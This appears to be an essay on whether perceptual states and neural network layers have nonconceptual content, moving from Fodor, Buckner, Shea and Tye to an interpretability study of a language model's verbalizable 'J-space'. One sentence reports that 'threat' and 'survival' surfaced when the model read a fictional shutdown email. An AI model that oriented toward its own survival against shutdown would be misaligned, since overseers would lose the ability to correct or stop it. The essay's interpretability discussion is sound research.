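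Raftopoulos replied in 2013 that knowledge affects only where the viewer directs her attention, after which early vision works by itself. Toribio, in *Nonconceptualism and the Cognitive Impenetrability of Early Vision*, answers that this is irrelevant because the usual definition concerns which concepts a subject must have, not how concepts exert their influence. Toribio argues that the general mistake is to confuse what causes a state with what is required to be in it. An experience might arise without the influence of concepts and still have its content only if the subject can use it as a reason for belief, which requires concepts. If "nonconceptual" means only "produced without the influence of concepts", the criterion is true but trivial.

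An older exchange, which Müller recounts, also suggests that encapsulation is not enough to make content nonconceptual. Fodor proposed that the encapsulated part of vision identifies things as dogs, because *dog* is the most abstract category whose members still look alike. Hilary Putnam thought this set no clear limit on what such a system could produce. If it can produce "dog", it is hard to see why it couldn't also produce "my king is in check". A fast, isolated process could produce that verdict in an experienced chess player, but few people would call the verdict's content nonconceptual.

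### Classifiers and transformers

The later layers of a feedforward classifier send nothing back to earlier ones, so every layer passes the test, including the last, where one unit stands for "cup". If passing were sufficient for nonconceptual content, the cup unit would have it for the same reason an edge detector does, and the test would not separate conceptual from nonconceptual content anywhere in the network.

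Raftopoulos and Müller could treat the weights of the late layers as stored knowledge about cups, much like a template, but the line this draws between early and late layers would be vague at best. The weights of the early layers come from the same training on the same pictures, and the layers in between have features for things like handles and wheels, which reflect neither general facts about surfaces nor knowledge of one kind of object.

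Training on labelled pictures also seems compatible with encapsulation, even though errors in the output change the weights in every layer. Some philosophers think that knowledge shapes human perception more slowly, through learning. Burnston (2021) argues that knowledge may create the conditions for perceptual learning, but that the learning process itself must operate outside its influence. A classifier fits this description well, because people supply the labels but the arithmetic of backpropagation is the same whatever the labels mean. Replacing "cup" with "class 17" throughout would produce the same weights.

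Some models that take both images and text as input first pass the image through a separate vision network that the text cannot affect. Others put words and image patches into one sequence and process them with the same layers. In models that generate text, each item can usually draw on earlier items in the sequence but not on later ones.

Suppose a prompt contains the duck-rabbit drawing, which can look like either animal, and the question "Where is the rabbit looking?" If the drawing comes first, the question cannot change the vectors for the drawing's patches, but if the question comes first, even the first layer can mix information from the word "rabbit" into the vector for the patch that shows the ears. By Raftopoulos and Müller's criterion, the same layer could have nonconceptual content when the drawing comes first and conceptual content when the question comes first. This would be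 odd if the vector represented the same edges in both cases.

Raftopoulos's reply about attention doesn't help much here, because "attention" in a transformer adds information from one vector to another as well as selecting where to look. But an influence from text isn't always an influence from concepts, since random letters before the drawing would also change the vectors. Researchers could put different texts before the same drawing and test whether the meaning of the text affects the patch vectors, and whether it changes what they represent. If the word "rabbit" affected only how the model grouped the lines, Tye could treat the case like the vase.

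Encapsulation is still useful evidence about hidden layers. Toribio's argument that an encapsulated state might require concepts applies to states that a subject can use as reasons, and nobody uses an edge detector's activity as a reason. If no concept helps produce that activity, we have good grounds for thinking it doesn't require any. This evidence supports nonconceptualism only on the state view.

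### The argument from concept learning

Peacocke and Adina Roskies have argued for nonconceptual content from the way people learn observational concepts, such as *red* or *round*:

1. People acquire the concept *red* from experiences of red things.
2. An experience that explains how someone acquired a concept cannot already require that concept.
3. Therefore, the experiences from which people acquire *red* do not require the concept *red*.

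Roskies adds that anyone who rejects the conclusion must say that observational concepts are innate. Fodor was willing to say this of nearly all concepts. In *Radical Concept Nativism*, Laurence and Margolis define the view as the thesis that virtually all lexical concepts, those that single words express, are innate, which would include *carburettor*. Fodor reasoned that learning consists in testing hypotheses, and that nobody can test a hypothesis about carburettors without already being able to represent them. *Origins of concepts* offers a different account, on which someone who learns a concept becomes able to produce a new representation of a property, with a new vehicle and a new content.

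The argument covers only the experiences through which someone acquires a concept, so an adult's experience of red might still require the concept *red*. And an infant might need some other concept, such as *surface*, before she could see anything as red.

In a network, hidden states would have to serve as experiences. Suppose engineers freeze a trained classifier's weights and train a single new output unit to recognise teapots. The states of the older layers occurred before the network could classify anything as a teapot, so they cannot require that category. The case is less clear when engineers train a whole classifier from scratch, because all the layers change together. Early layers process a picture first, but during training their features may still be developing when the later layers begin to separate the categories.

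### How detection and pooling build categories

Cameron Buckner thinks convolutional networks show how general representations can develop from particular examples. Buckner, in *Deep Learning*, describes a cycle of three operations.

Take a window of four pixels, with brightness 2 in both pixels on the left and 9 in both on the right. A filter for vertical edges subtracts the left side from the right:

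(9 + 9) − (2 + 2) = 14.

A filter for horizontal edges subtracts the top from the bottom and gets (2 + 9) − (2 + 9) = 0. Next, a detection unit for each filter passes on the result only if it exceeds a threshold, so 14 gets through and 0 does not. Finally, a max-pooling unit passes on the larger of the two detectors' outputs, 14.

Rotating the window a quarter turn puts the dark pixels at the top. The vertical filter now gives 0 and the horizontal one gives 14, so the pooling unit again passes on 14. Later layers therefore receive the same value for an edge in either direction. In most networks, pooling units instead take the largest value from neighbouring places, which discards the exact position in the same way.

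The next layers apply the same operations to these simplified results and can pick out outlines, then parts of objects, and then whole objects. In the final layers, a unit may respond to a cup regardless of its size, position or angle. Buckner calls this process transformational abstraction. He thinks it provides a mechanism that empiricists such as John Locke lacked when they said the mind forms general ideas by leaving out the differences between particular things.

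The architecture doesn't guarantee abstraction. Buckner notes that deep networks can memorise the labels of very large sets of pictures, even when researchers assign the labels at random. Such a network sorts its training pictures correctly without finding anything that the members of a class share, so the evidence for abstraction is how well a network classifies new pictures. Engineers discourage memorising by, for example, shifting the pictures slightly or switching off some units during training.

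When abstraction occurs, it produces a general representation from more specific ones. If the early features have nonconceptual content, this is at least a first step from nonconceptual content towards concepts. On the loosest standard, the cup unit is already a concept. By Crane's or Heck's standard it is not, because the classifier makes no inferences from the presence of a cup. In Shea's terms, a concept connects content-specific processing with general-purpose reasoning, and the network has only the content-specific processing.

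### Can resemblance lead to concepts of objects?

Around 1900, Edmund Husserl argued that nobody could acquire a concept just by noticing resemblances. A learner who sees a red square, a red triangle and a green triangle could group the red triangle with the square by colour or with the green triangle by shape. To acquire the concept *red*, she must group things by colour. If a further resemblance picks out colour as the relevant respect, we must explain what makes that resemblance relevant, and so on without end. If she already grasps the respect in which red things are alike, she already has the concept. Fodor likewise held that we cannot explain similarity of content without presupposing identity of content.

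Convolutional networks seem to face the same problem if they form categories by pooling what is similar, but they don't have to represent the respect in which things are alike. If the trainer gives the red square and the red triangle the same label, responding to colour reduces the network's error and responding to shape doesn't, so training adjusts the weights to respond to colour. The network doesn't need the concept *red* for this, even if the trainer used it to choose the labels.

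A related worry, which draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine, is harder to answer. We can say "water" whenever water is present without thinking of it as one thing or several. A system that only registers resemblance might respond to cups in the same way, without distinguishing one cup from two, or the same cup from another just like it. According to this objection, representing objects requires something like the logical vocabulary of identity, plurals and quantifiers such as "every". An ordinary classifier gives the label "cup" to a picture of one cup and to a picture of three, and it has no state that represents a cup as the one from the previous picture. One remedy would be to combine the network with a language of thought, whose symbols become active once statistical learning has brought the network close enough to a category.

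However, keeping track of an object may not require logical vocabulary. Raftopoulos and Müller cite an experiment by Fei Xu and Susan Carey in which a toy truck went behind a screen and a toy duck came out. Ten-month-old infants were not surprised to see the duck, but they were surprised when nothing came out. They seemed to follow a single thing by its path, regardless of what it looked like. Raftopoulos and Müller regard this as a nonconceptual way to represent objects. If they are right, these infants can follow an object without using its kind to identify it. A classifier, which can recognise kinds without following any object, may then lack a perceptual ability as well as a logical one.

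### Content from states without content

Fodor also presented connectionists with a dilemma. If representations are distributed over neurons, connectionists are only describing how a brain implements a mind. If representations are distributed over other representations, connectionists are only building new contents out of old ones. Shea replies in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* that there is a third possibility, because units can carry information without representing anything.

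Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, for example, trained a network to classify colours. One version received 12 measurements of the light from a sample, each written as eight binary digits. A measurement of 211, for instance, becomes 11010011, and each digit goes to a different input unit. A single unit's 1 or 0 depends on the light, but it can be interpreted only as part of the whole number.

NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English, illustrates how content might begin. Before training, its hidden activity already correlated with many properties of the text, but it did not form clusters that the output layer could use. Training produced separate clusters for vowels and consonants, and the output layer used the difference to choose the right pronunciation. On theories that tie content to what a system uses, the clusters represent vowels and consonants, whereas the earlier activity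 represented nothing. The network did not infer the new contents from older ones. Shea still counts the process as learning, unlike a change caused by a bump on the head, because the network extracted information from examples.

He thinks something similar may happen in infants. Half an hour after birth, they already tend to look at moving patterns arranged like a face. This tendency gives a second system the input it needs to learn to recognise particular people, such as John. What the infant sees carries information about John from the start, but she can represent him only after she learns to recognise his face.

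Shea's argument poses a problem for the argument from concept learning. Even if the states that lead to a concept do not require having that concept, they might have no content at all. A conceptualist could say that infants start out with information alone, which would be close to the contentless "perceptual sensitivity" that McDowell allows them. That would avoid Fodor's nativism without accepting nonconceptual content. This position is hard to defend for infants, who presumably see the world as being some way before they have the concept *red*, but much easier to defend for the hidden layers of a half-trained network.

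Shea accepts nonconceptual representations, which he defines as psychological states that can be correct or incorrect but have no constituents. For example, an animal could be in a state that means there is a snake on the ground, even though no part of that state stands for snakes or the ground. By this definition, a network can learn a new representation without learning a new concept. NETtalk's vowel cluster would be nonconceptual if it has no constituents and is not a constituent of any larger representation.

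### How deep would concepts begin?

Raftopoulos and Müller hold that content becomes conceptual at the point where knowledge about particular kinds of object first influences processing. In a classifier, this would happen somewhere in the later layers if stored templates count as knowledge, and nowhere if only feedback counts. In a transformer that processes words and image patches together, it could happen in the first layer and might depend on the order of words and patches in the prompt.

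Buckner's account suggests no boundary between features and concepts, because each round of detection and pooling makes the features a little more general. If Husserl was right, no number of layers would be enough to produce concepts, since each new layer would only register resemblances among resemblances. The argument from concept learning implies nothing directly about depth, because it concerns what a system must have before it learns a concept.

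On Shea's account, content may begin at one layer and become conceptual at another. The input units of the colour network have no content individually, and a hidden layer may acquire content once later layers rely on its clusters. Whether this content is conceptual depends on what else the system does with it.

Whether a layer carries conceptual content could therefore depend on the system it belongs to. Engineers have built many image-and-text models by removing the last layer of a trained vision network and passing the remaining network's vectors to a language model. Suppose the vision network's weights stay fixed, so that a picture of a cup produces the same vector as before. On its own, the vision network could use that vector only to classify the picture, but the language model might use it to infer that the cup would break if dropped. If having a concept depends on such inferences,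 the vector could come to carry conceptual content without any change in the layer that produced it.

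## What Tye's theory of experience asks of a network

When a vision network passes its results to a language model, the language model can reason about what is in the picture. Michael Tye places conscious experience at a similar point, between the senses and the system that forms beliefs. He also requires experience to have nonconceptual content, so on his theory a network whose accessible states all had conceptual content would not have experiences, however capable it was.

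### The clauses of PANIC

Tye is a representationalist, which means he thinks what an experience is like depends only on what it represents. In his 1995 book *Ten Problems of Consciousness*, he identified what an experience is like with Poised Abstract Nonconceptual Intentional Content, or PANIC.

In *Nonconceptual Content, Richness, and Fineness of Grain*, Tye says that visual experiences, like beliefs, have intentional content, meaning accuracy conditions. He extends the idea to bodily sensations, so that a pain in a finger, for example, represents damage in the finger.

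"Abstract" means that no particular object is part of the content. If someone replaces the orange a woman is looking at with an indistinguishable one while she blinks, her experience stays the same. It could also be the same if she were hallucinating the orange. A network can easily meet this condition, since an edge detector's activity can represent an edge at a certain place without representing the edge of a particular plate.

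The nonconceptual clause separates experience from belief. A man's belief that there is milk in the fridge has content, need not concern any particular carton, and readily affects his other beliefs and his desires. But having this belief doesn't feel like seeing the milk there. Tye's explanation is that the belief requires the concepts *milk* and *fridge*, while an experience doesn't require concepts that match what it represents.

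A state is poised if it is available to affect beliefs and desires directly. It doesn't have to affect them every time, so someone can see a clock without forming any belief about it. This requirement excludes states in early vision, such as those that register zero-crossings, because they influence beliefs only through later stages. It also excludes blindsight, because the information that guides the patients' guesses is not available to produce beliefs about what is in front of them.

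| State | Nonconceptual? | Poised? | An experience, according to Tye? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believing that there is milk in the fridge | No | Yes | No |
| Registering a zero-crossing | Yes | No | No |
| Registering a light in blindsight | Yes | No | No |
| Seeing the shade red-27 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary image classifier fails Tye's test whatever kind of content its edge detectors have, because it has no beliefs or desires for that content to be poised to affect. A language model is a more interesting case because it has states that play part of the role of beliefs, such as those that lead it to give one answer to a question rather than another.

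Tye combined PANIC with a causal covariation theory of representation, which faces the disjunction problem. The two theories are independent, so someone who instead explains a network's content by its training can still ask whether that content satisfies the PANIC clauses.

### Arrays as vehicles

Tye also proposed that perceptual experience carries these contents in map-like arrays, an idea that draws on Marr's account of vision. Each cell corresponds to one line of sight from the viewer and contains symbols for features of the surface in that direction, such as its distance, orientation, colour and texture.

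Suppose a woman looks at a red cup on a white table. The cell for a line of sight slightly left of straight ahead might contain symbols for a smooth, dark red surface half a metre away that curves back from her. The cell below it might contain symbols for a flat white surface. The arrangement of the cells represents that the cup is above the table, so no symbol records this. No symbol means *cup* either. A later process can attach that description to a group of cells if the woman has the concept, but the array can be the same whether or not she has it.

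Some networks that process images contain something similar to Tye's array of cells. One common design, the vision transformer, cuts a picture 224 pixels square into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels square. It then computes a vector for each patch that carries information about several features of that part of the picture. Unlike Tye's cells, these vectors also mix in information from other patches, and they correspond to places in a photograph rather than directions from a viewer's body.

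The resemblance matters less than it may seem to, because Tye's conditions concern a state's content and the role that content plays. A state in some other format could meet them, but an array that had no effect on belief would not.

### Byrne's objection to the nonconceptual clause

In 2003 Alex Byrne argued that the nonconceptual clause, which is meant to exclude beliefs, fails to do so on either the state view or the content view.

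On the state view, the clause allows a novice's experience of red-27 to have the same content as a colour expert's belief about the chip. But Tye identifies what an experience is like with its content. If the expert's belief shares that content, the content alone cannot explain why the experience has a felt quality that the belief lacks. The kind of state the experience is, or the role it plays, would have to explain the difference.

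The content view would separate experiences from beliefs, but it is a stronger claim than the paint chip example supports. It also depends on a disputed theory of belief. If Stalnaker is right, the contents of beliefs have no concepts as parts either, so beliefs also satisfy the clause.

Tye replied to Byrne in *The Panic Theory* (2003), and his later chapter on fineness of grain bears on both halves of the objection. There he distinguishes nonconceptual states from "robustly" nonconceptual ones, whose contents are also nonconceptual. He holds that visual experiences are robustly nonconceptual. On his view, their contents are composed of things like colours and shapes, while the contents of thoughts are composed of concepts.

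This commits Tye to the content view, which handles the case of the expert and the novice because their states now differ in content. It won't persuade a follower of Stalnaker. Tye could instead exclude beliefs by requiring that a poised state be the output of a sensory system. But that requirement would already separate belief from experience, and it would be unclear why the content also had to be nonconceptual.

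On the state view, any contentful state of a network without concepts automatically meets the clause, so the triviality problem returns. On the content view, researchers have to find out how the state's parts combine and what the rest of the network does with them. If the sensory requirement is what excludes beliefs, the main question about a text-only model is whether receiving text counts as sensing.

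### How Tye's view changed

In *Consciousness Revisited* (2009), Tye seemed to abandon the idea that the phenomenal character of an experience, or what the experience is like, is a content. Speaks (2015) reconstructs the reasoning in *Is Phenomenal Character Out There in the World?* as follows. When we attend to our own experience of a red wall, we are aware only of qualities that the experience represents outside things as having. Yet we are also aware of what the experience is like. So what it is like to experience red is a quality of outside things, namely the colour red. Tye concluded that phenomenal character is "out there in the world".

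Speaks objects that if the phenomenal character of experiencing red is simply the colour red, then a red pen has that character. There would then be something it is like to be the pen, assuming there is something it is like to be anything that has a phenomenal character. Tye replies that an experience has its phenomenal character in roughly the way a predicate has its meaning. The word "red" represents a colour without being that colour, and an experience likewise has the character red by representing red.

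Speaks argues that this makes the new view a restatement of the old one, because what it is like for a perceiver still depends on her having an experience that represents red in the right way, as representationalists had always said. If he is right, the change makes no difference to what a network would need. The pen is red whether or not any network receives a picture of it, and a representationalist still has to explain which ways of representing red are the right ones.

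Tye made a larger change in his 2021 book, *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*. According to a review of the book, he was addressing a puzzle about borderline cases. A creature seems to be either conscious or not, since even faint consciousness is definitely consciousness, but the physical states that might underlie consciousness, such as patterns of brain activity, have borderline cases. Tye's solution is that the fundamental constituents of matter have a bare form of consciousness with no particular character, and that representation supplies the character in creatures like us.

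The fundamental entities form a conscious subject when they make up states that play the role global workspace theory assigns to conscious states. In this theory from cognitive science, many specialised brain processes work separately and in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace where many of them can access it. Tye connects this with being poised, so searching a network for a workspace is also indirectly relevant to his older clause about being poised.

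### Finding what a language model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported such a search in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for internal states that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is ready to put into words, then tested whether the model also reasons with them. They take no position on whether the model has experiences, and the study is not a test of Tye's theory. Treating the states they found as poised is an inference from their experiments.

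For each chunk of text, or token, the model computes a vector that successive layers update. At the last layer, multiplying the vector by a fixed matrix *W* gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and these scores determine what it is likely to write next. The Jacobian lens estimates how an earlier vector tends to affect these later scores. Let **h**(*ℓ*, *t*) be the vector at layer *ℓ* and position *t*. The lens uses a matrix of averaged rates of change:

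*J*(*ℓ*) = average of ∂**h**(final, *t*′) / ∂**h**(*ℓ*, *t*)

The average covers starting positions *t*, later positions *t*′ (including *t* itself) and a thousand prompts. Each entry in the matrix tells us how much one number in the final vector changes, on average, for a small change in one number of the earlier vector. To read a vector **h** at layer *ℓ*, the researchers compute

lens(**h**) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*(*ℓ*) **h**))

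where "norm" rescales the vector and "softmax" converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The result is a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model write, either immediately or later.

Averaging separates a general readiness to mention something from an effect in one context. Suppose that a small push in one direction changes the score for "soccer" by 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 in three prompts, for an average of 0.5. A small push in a second direction changes it by 1.5, −0.7 and −0.8, for an average of 0. The second direction has the largest single effect, but only the first raises the score on average, so only the first will register in the lens.

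Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. The "J-space" is the set of vectors that can be formed by adding together a few of these directions with nonnegative weights. Through most of the middle and later layers, typically about 25 directions were active above chance. Together they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

The 25 active directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because some of them are for related words. After the single word "shark", for example, the lens showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present at a time across all the relevant layers, and one or two at any single layer.

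### Ready for more than speech

The lens selects states by their effect on words, so we would expect them to affect what the model reports. In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model gave that answer. When the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby".

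More surprisingly, the same directions also affect reasoning that the model doesn't write out. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8" without writing "spider", but the spider direction is active in its middle layers. Replacing it with the ant direction changes the answer to "6". Across 50 similar prompts, such replacements produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5.

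The remaining variance has much less influence on these answers. For 90 prompts, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations to find a vector for the unspoken idea, then split the vector into its J-space part and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, although that part carried only about 10% to 15% of the vector's variance. Swapping the rest did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the relevant J-space directions at their original values. The rest apparently had most of its effect by changing what later layers put into the J-space.

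These states are good candidates for being poised if a model's answers and the steps by which it reaches them are its closest equivalents to beliefs. Such states can affect a conclusion even when the model never mentions them. The comparison is weaker for desire, because we learn little from a model's answers to questions about spiders about whether it wants anything.

The same experiments make the contents look less like experience and more like thought. The researchers swapped France for China in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered each question for China. This is close to what the Texas case lacked, a single swap that works in many combinations. But over 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Swaps worked best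 for countries and poorly for number words.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses to the study, written at Anthropic's invitation. In it, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, remark that the contents of the J-space look conceptualised. By Heck's standard, they seem to be right at least about the countries, since the same element recurs in different combinations and changes the conclusion appropriately.

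Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, think the human workspace has acquired a quasi-symbolic language of thought, which a continuous system of neurons carries out in an all-or-none way. They see a possible parallel in the J-space, where a few tokens score far higher than all the others. If human conscious content is always symbol-like, that is also awkward for Tye, because people seem to be conscious of the difference between red-27 and red-29 when they have only the symbol *red* for both.

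Butlin and his co-authors also bring up Peter Carruthers's view that valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a feeling, is a nonconceptual representation of how good or bad something is. The J-space contains words for emotional reactions, and when Sonnet 4.5 read a fictional email announcing its own shutdown, "threat" and "survival" appeared in the lens. On Carruthers's account, this would not show that the model was in a state that felt bad, because representing something under the concept *threat* is different from representing its badness nonconceptually.

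### From a mixture to a choice

Gurnee and colleagues also fed the model something between two words. They took the vectors with which the model first encodes two country names, **a** and **b**, and replaced one name in a sentence with the mixture

(1 − *α*)**b** + *α***a**.

At *α* = 0 the input is the second country, at *α* = 1 it is the first, and at 0.5 it is halfway between them. The researchers did this for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". At every layer they measured how far the activation lay along the line from the activation at *α* = 0 to the one at *α* = 1.

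In the early layers, that position tracked the mixture roughly in proportion. An input with 30% of the first country gave an activation about 30% of the way along. From about layer 38 (the study numbers layers by percentage depth), the position was near one end or the other and switched abruptly as *α* passed a threshold. The J-space starts to show coherent contents at about the same depth.

The main measurement of position did not use the lens, so the lens's bias toward words cannot explain the result. The result is direct evidence that the model replaces a graded code with a nearly categorical one as information becomes available for reasoning. But it does not establish what the graded code represents. No country lies halfway between France and China in the relevant sense, so an early activation halfway between those for the two countries may represent nothing in particular. The ring of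 weekdays gave a similar reason for caution.

Mixing two inputs that have a real intermediate, such as two shades of red, would be more informative. If the model kept the intermediate shade in the layers where it reasons, that would count against a general switch to categories. Dehaene and Naccache propose a related experiment that varies the contrast of an image and checks whether the J-space responses switch on at a threshold. But their experiment concerns whether a content enters the J-space, and a faint picture that enters all at once could still have finely graded content.

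The switch at layer 38 concerns which country the model represents, and even a system that is not conscious at all can have a definite content. So the switch does not bear directly on Tye's puzzle about borderline consciousness either.

### The line length outside the accessible set

The most convincing continuous code so far is the one Claude uses to track the length of a line, and Gurnee and colleagues checked whether it enters the J-space. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of limited width and set it three separate tasks. It had to continue the passage with line breaks in the right places, state the length of a line, or give only the first letter of the number for that length.

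When the model continued a passage, it broke the lines correctly, though no numbers appeared in the lens. The researchers swapped the direction for each number in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties, and the line breaks stayed where they were. When they asked for the length, the model answered "46", number tokens appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer to "65". When they asked for the first letter, the model answered "F", for "forty", and the swap changed this to "S". Results were similar across 11 passages.

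Poised content in a language model may be word-like, and continuous content may mostly not be poised. If so, the line-breaking code would be nonconceptual but not poised, like an early visual state that does its job without being available for reasoning. The number that appears on request would be poised but conceptual, like a belief, so neither state would satisfy PANIC. This comparison with Tye's clauses is again an inference, since the researchers were asking which tasks depend on the J-space.

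The split is not this clear-cut, partly because a task can bring information into the accessible set, as the question about length did. Tye requires only that a state be available to affect beliefs directly, so someone could argue that the length was poised all along and the question merely made use of it. Whether that is right depends on what counts as a direct effect. If the model has to translate its continuous code into numbers before it can reason about the length, the code affects the answer only through a later stage, as a zero-crossing affects what a person believes. If later layers can use the continuous code itself, it has a better claim to being poised.

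The numbers that appear may not be exact either. In another experiment, the model silently counted the characters in a 40-character line. The lens showed "forty", but also 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". These could be rival guesses, or they could work together as an approximate code, as the overlapping features for line length do. If they work together, a combination of directions that each match a word could have a content that no single word expresses. Researchers could distinguish these readings by changing the relative strengths of neighbouring numbers and seeing whether the model's later estimates shift gradually.

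### What a lens made of words can miss

The lens has a direction for each single token in the vocabulary and no others. If the model had a poised representation of a shade that has no token, the basic lens could return only the nearest words, such as "red" or "dark". Finding word-like contents with the lens is therefore weak evidence that all accessible contents are word-like.

Gurnee and colleagues have evidence that the lens misses part of the model's workspace. They measured how strongly each layer amplifies different directions, assuming that information for general use should be amplified more. At their peak, directions from the lens were amplified about ten times as much as random directions. But some layers amplified certain features from sparse autoencoders even more. The researchers suggest that these features may lie closer to the real workspace because they don't have to match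 single tokens. This explanation leaves open whether the features are like longer phrases or like something that no phrase captures.

The researchers found that what lies outside the J-space had little effect in their tests. Those tests used ideas with one-word names, such as "spider" and "China", and checked whether the model produced the right word. They are good evidence that the J-space carries what the model needs to name China, but they don't show how the model would use a shade it had no name for.

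Being ready to put something into words is a stricter requirement than being poised. Evans's observer can see that two chips differ in colour and come to believe it, though she has no word for either shade. In Tye's theory, her experience is poised because it can produce that belief.

One result suggests that a language model may do something comparable. The researchers inserted a French sentence into a Spanish passage and asked the model whether the passage changed language partway through. They also swapped the model's directions for "Spanish" and "French" across the question. This swap changed the model's answer when they asked which language the passage was in, but the model still answered "Yes" when they asked whether the language changed. The model's detection of the change therefore did not depend on its accessible label for the language. Similarly, when the researchers suppressed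 the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, the model remained about as good at judging whether a sentence was grammatical or a review was positive.

Such judgments might rely on states that are poised in Tye's sense but not word-like, or they might resemble the guesses in blindsight. In people, the main difference between the two is whether they form and use the belief without prompting. One could test a model with a problem that requires it to notice the change of language on its own and use that fact to reach a further conclusion. If the model succeeded without the J-space, the case for poised content outside it would be much stronger.

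### Visual detail that the language model does not use

Models that accept images are a better place to look for a state that meets both clauses. They have an array of patch vectors that carries fine visual detail, and a language model that can reason about what the array contains. The lens works on these models too. For example, it showed that Sonnet 4.5 had recognised a picture as showing a face.

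A network can have the array without its detail being poised. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2025), Stephanie Fu and colleagues compared several open vision-language models with their own image encoders, the parts that turn a picture into vectors, on tasks such as judging depth and matching corresponding points in two images. For each task, they read an answer directly from the encoder's vectors and also asked the full model in words. The full models did much worse than their encoders, sometimes little better than chance.

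Fu and colleagues found that the detail was still easy to read from the vectors inside the language model, so it had not been lost on the way there. The main problem was that the language model used it poorly, and its answers tended to follow biases it had learned from text. These were open models from 2025, and stronger ones may use more of what their encoders provide.

In Tye's terms, which Fu and colleagues don't use, the unused detail looks nonconceptual but not poised. A researcher's probe can recover it from the system, but it isn't in a position to affect the model's output.

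This failure in particular models does not show that a network cannot satisfy both clauses. To test for both, researchers could show a model pairs of colour patches in shades it cannot name reliably, ask whether the patches match, and have it use the answer in a further task, such as picking the right tin of paint to repair a wall. They would then look for the state that distinguishes the shades and alter it slightly. If small changes to the state produced correspondingly small changes in which tins the model accepted, and removing the colour words from the model's J-space made no difference, the state would be fine-grained and available for reasoning without a name.

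That would satisfy the state view's version of the nonconceptual clause if the model lacked concepts for the shades. Tye's robust version also requires the content to differ in kind from the content of a thought. Researchers would have to find out whether the state recombines and enters into inference as the country directions do, or whether the model only compares it with other states of the same sort, as a person compares two color chips held side by side.
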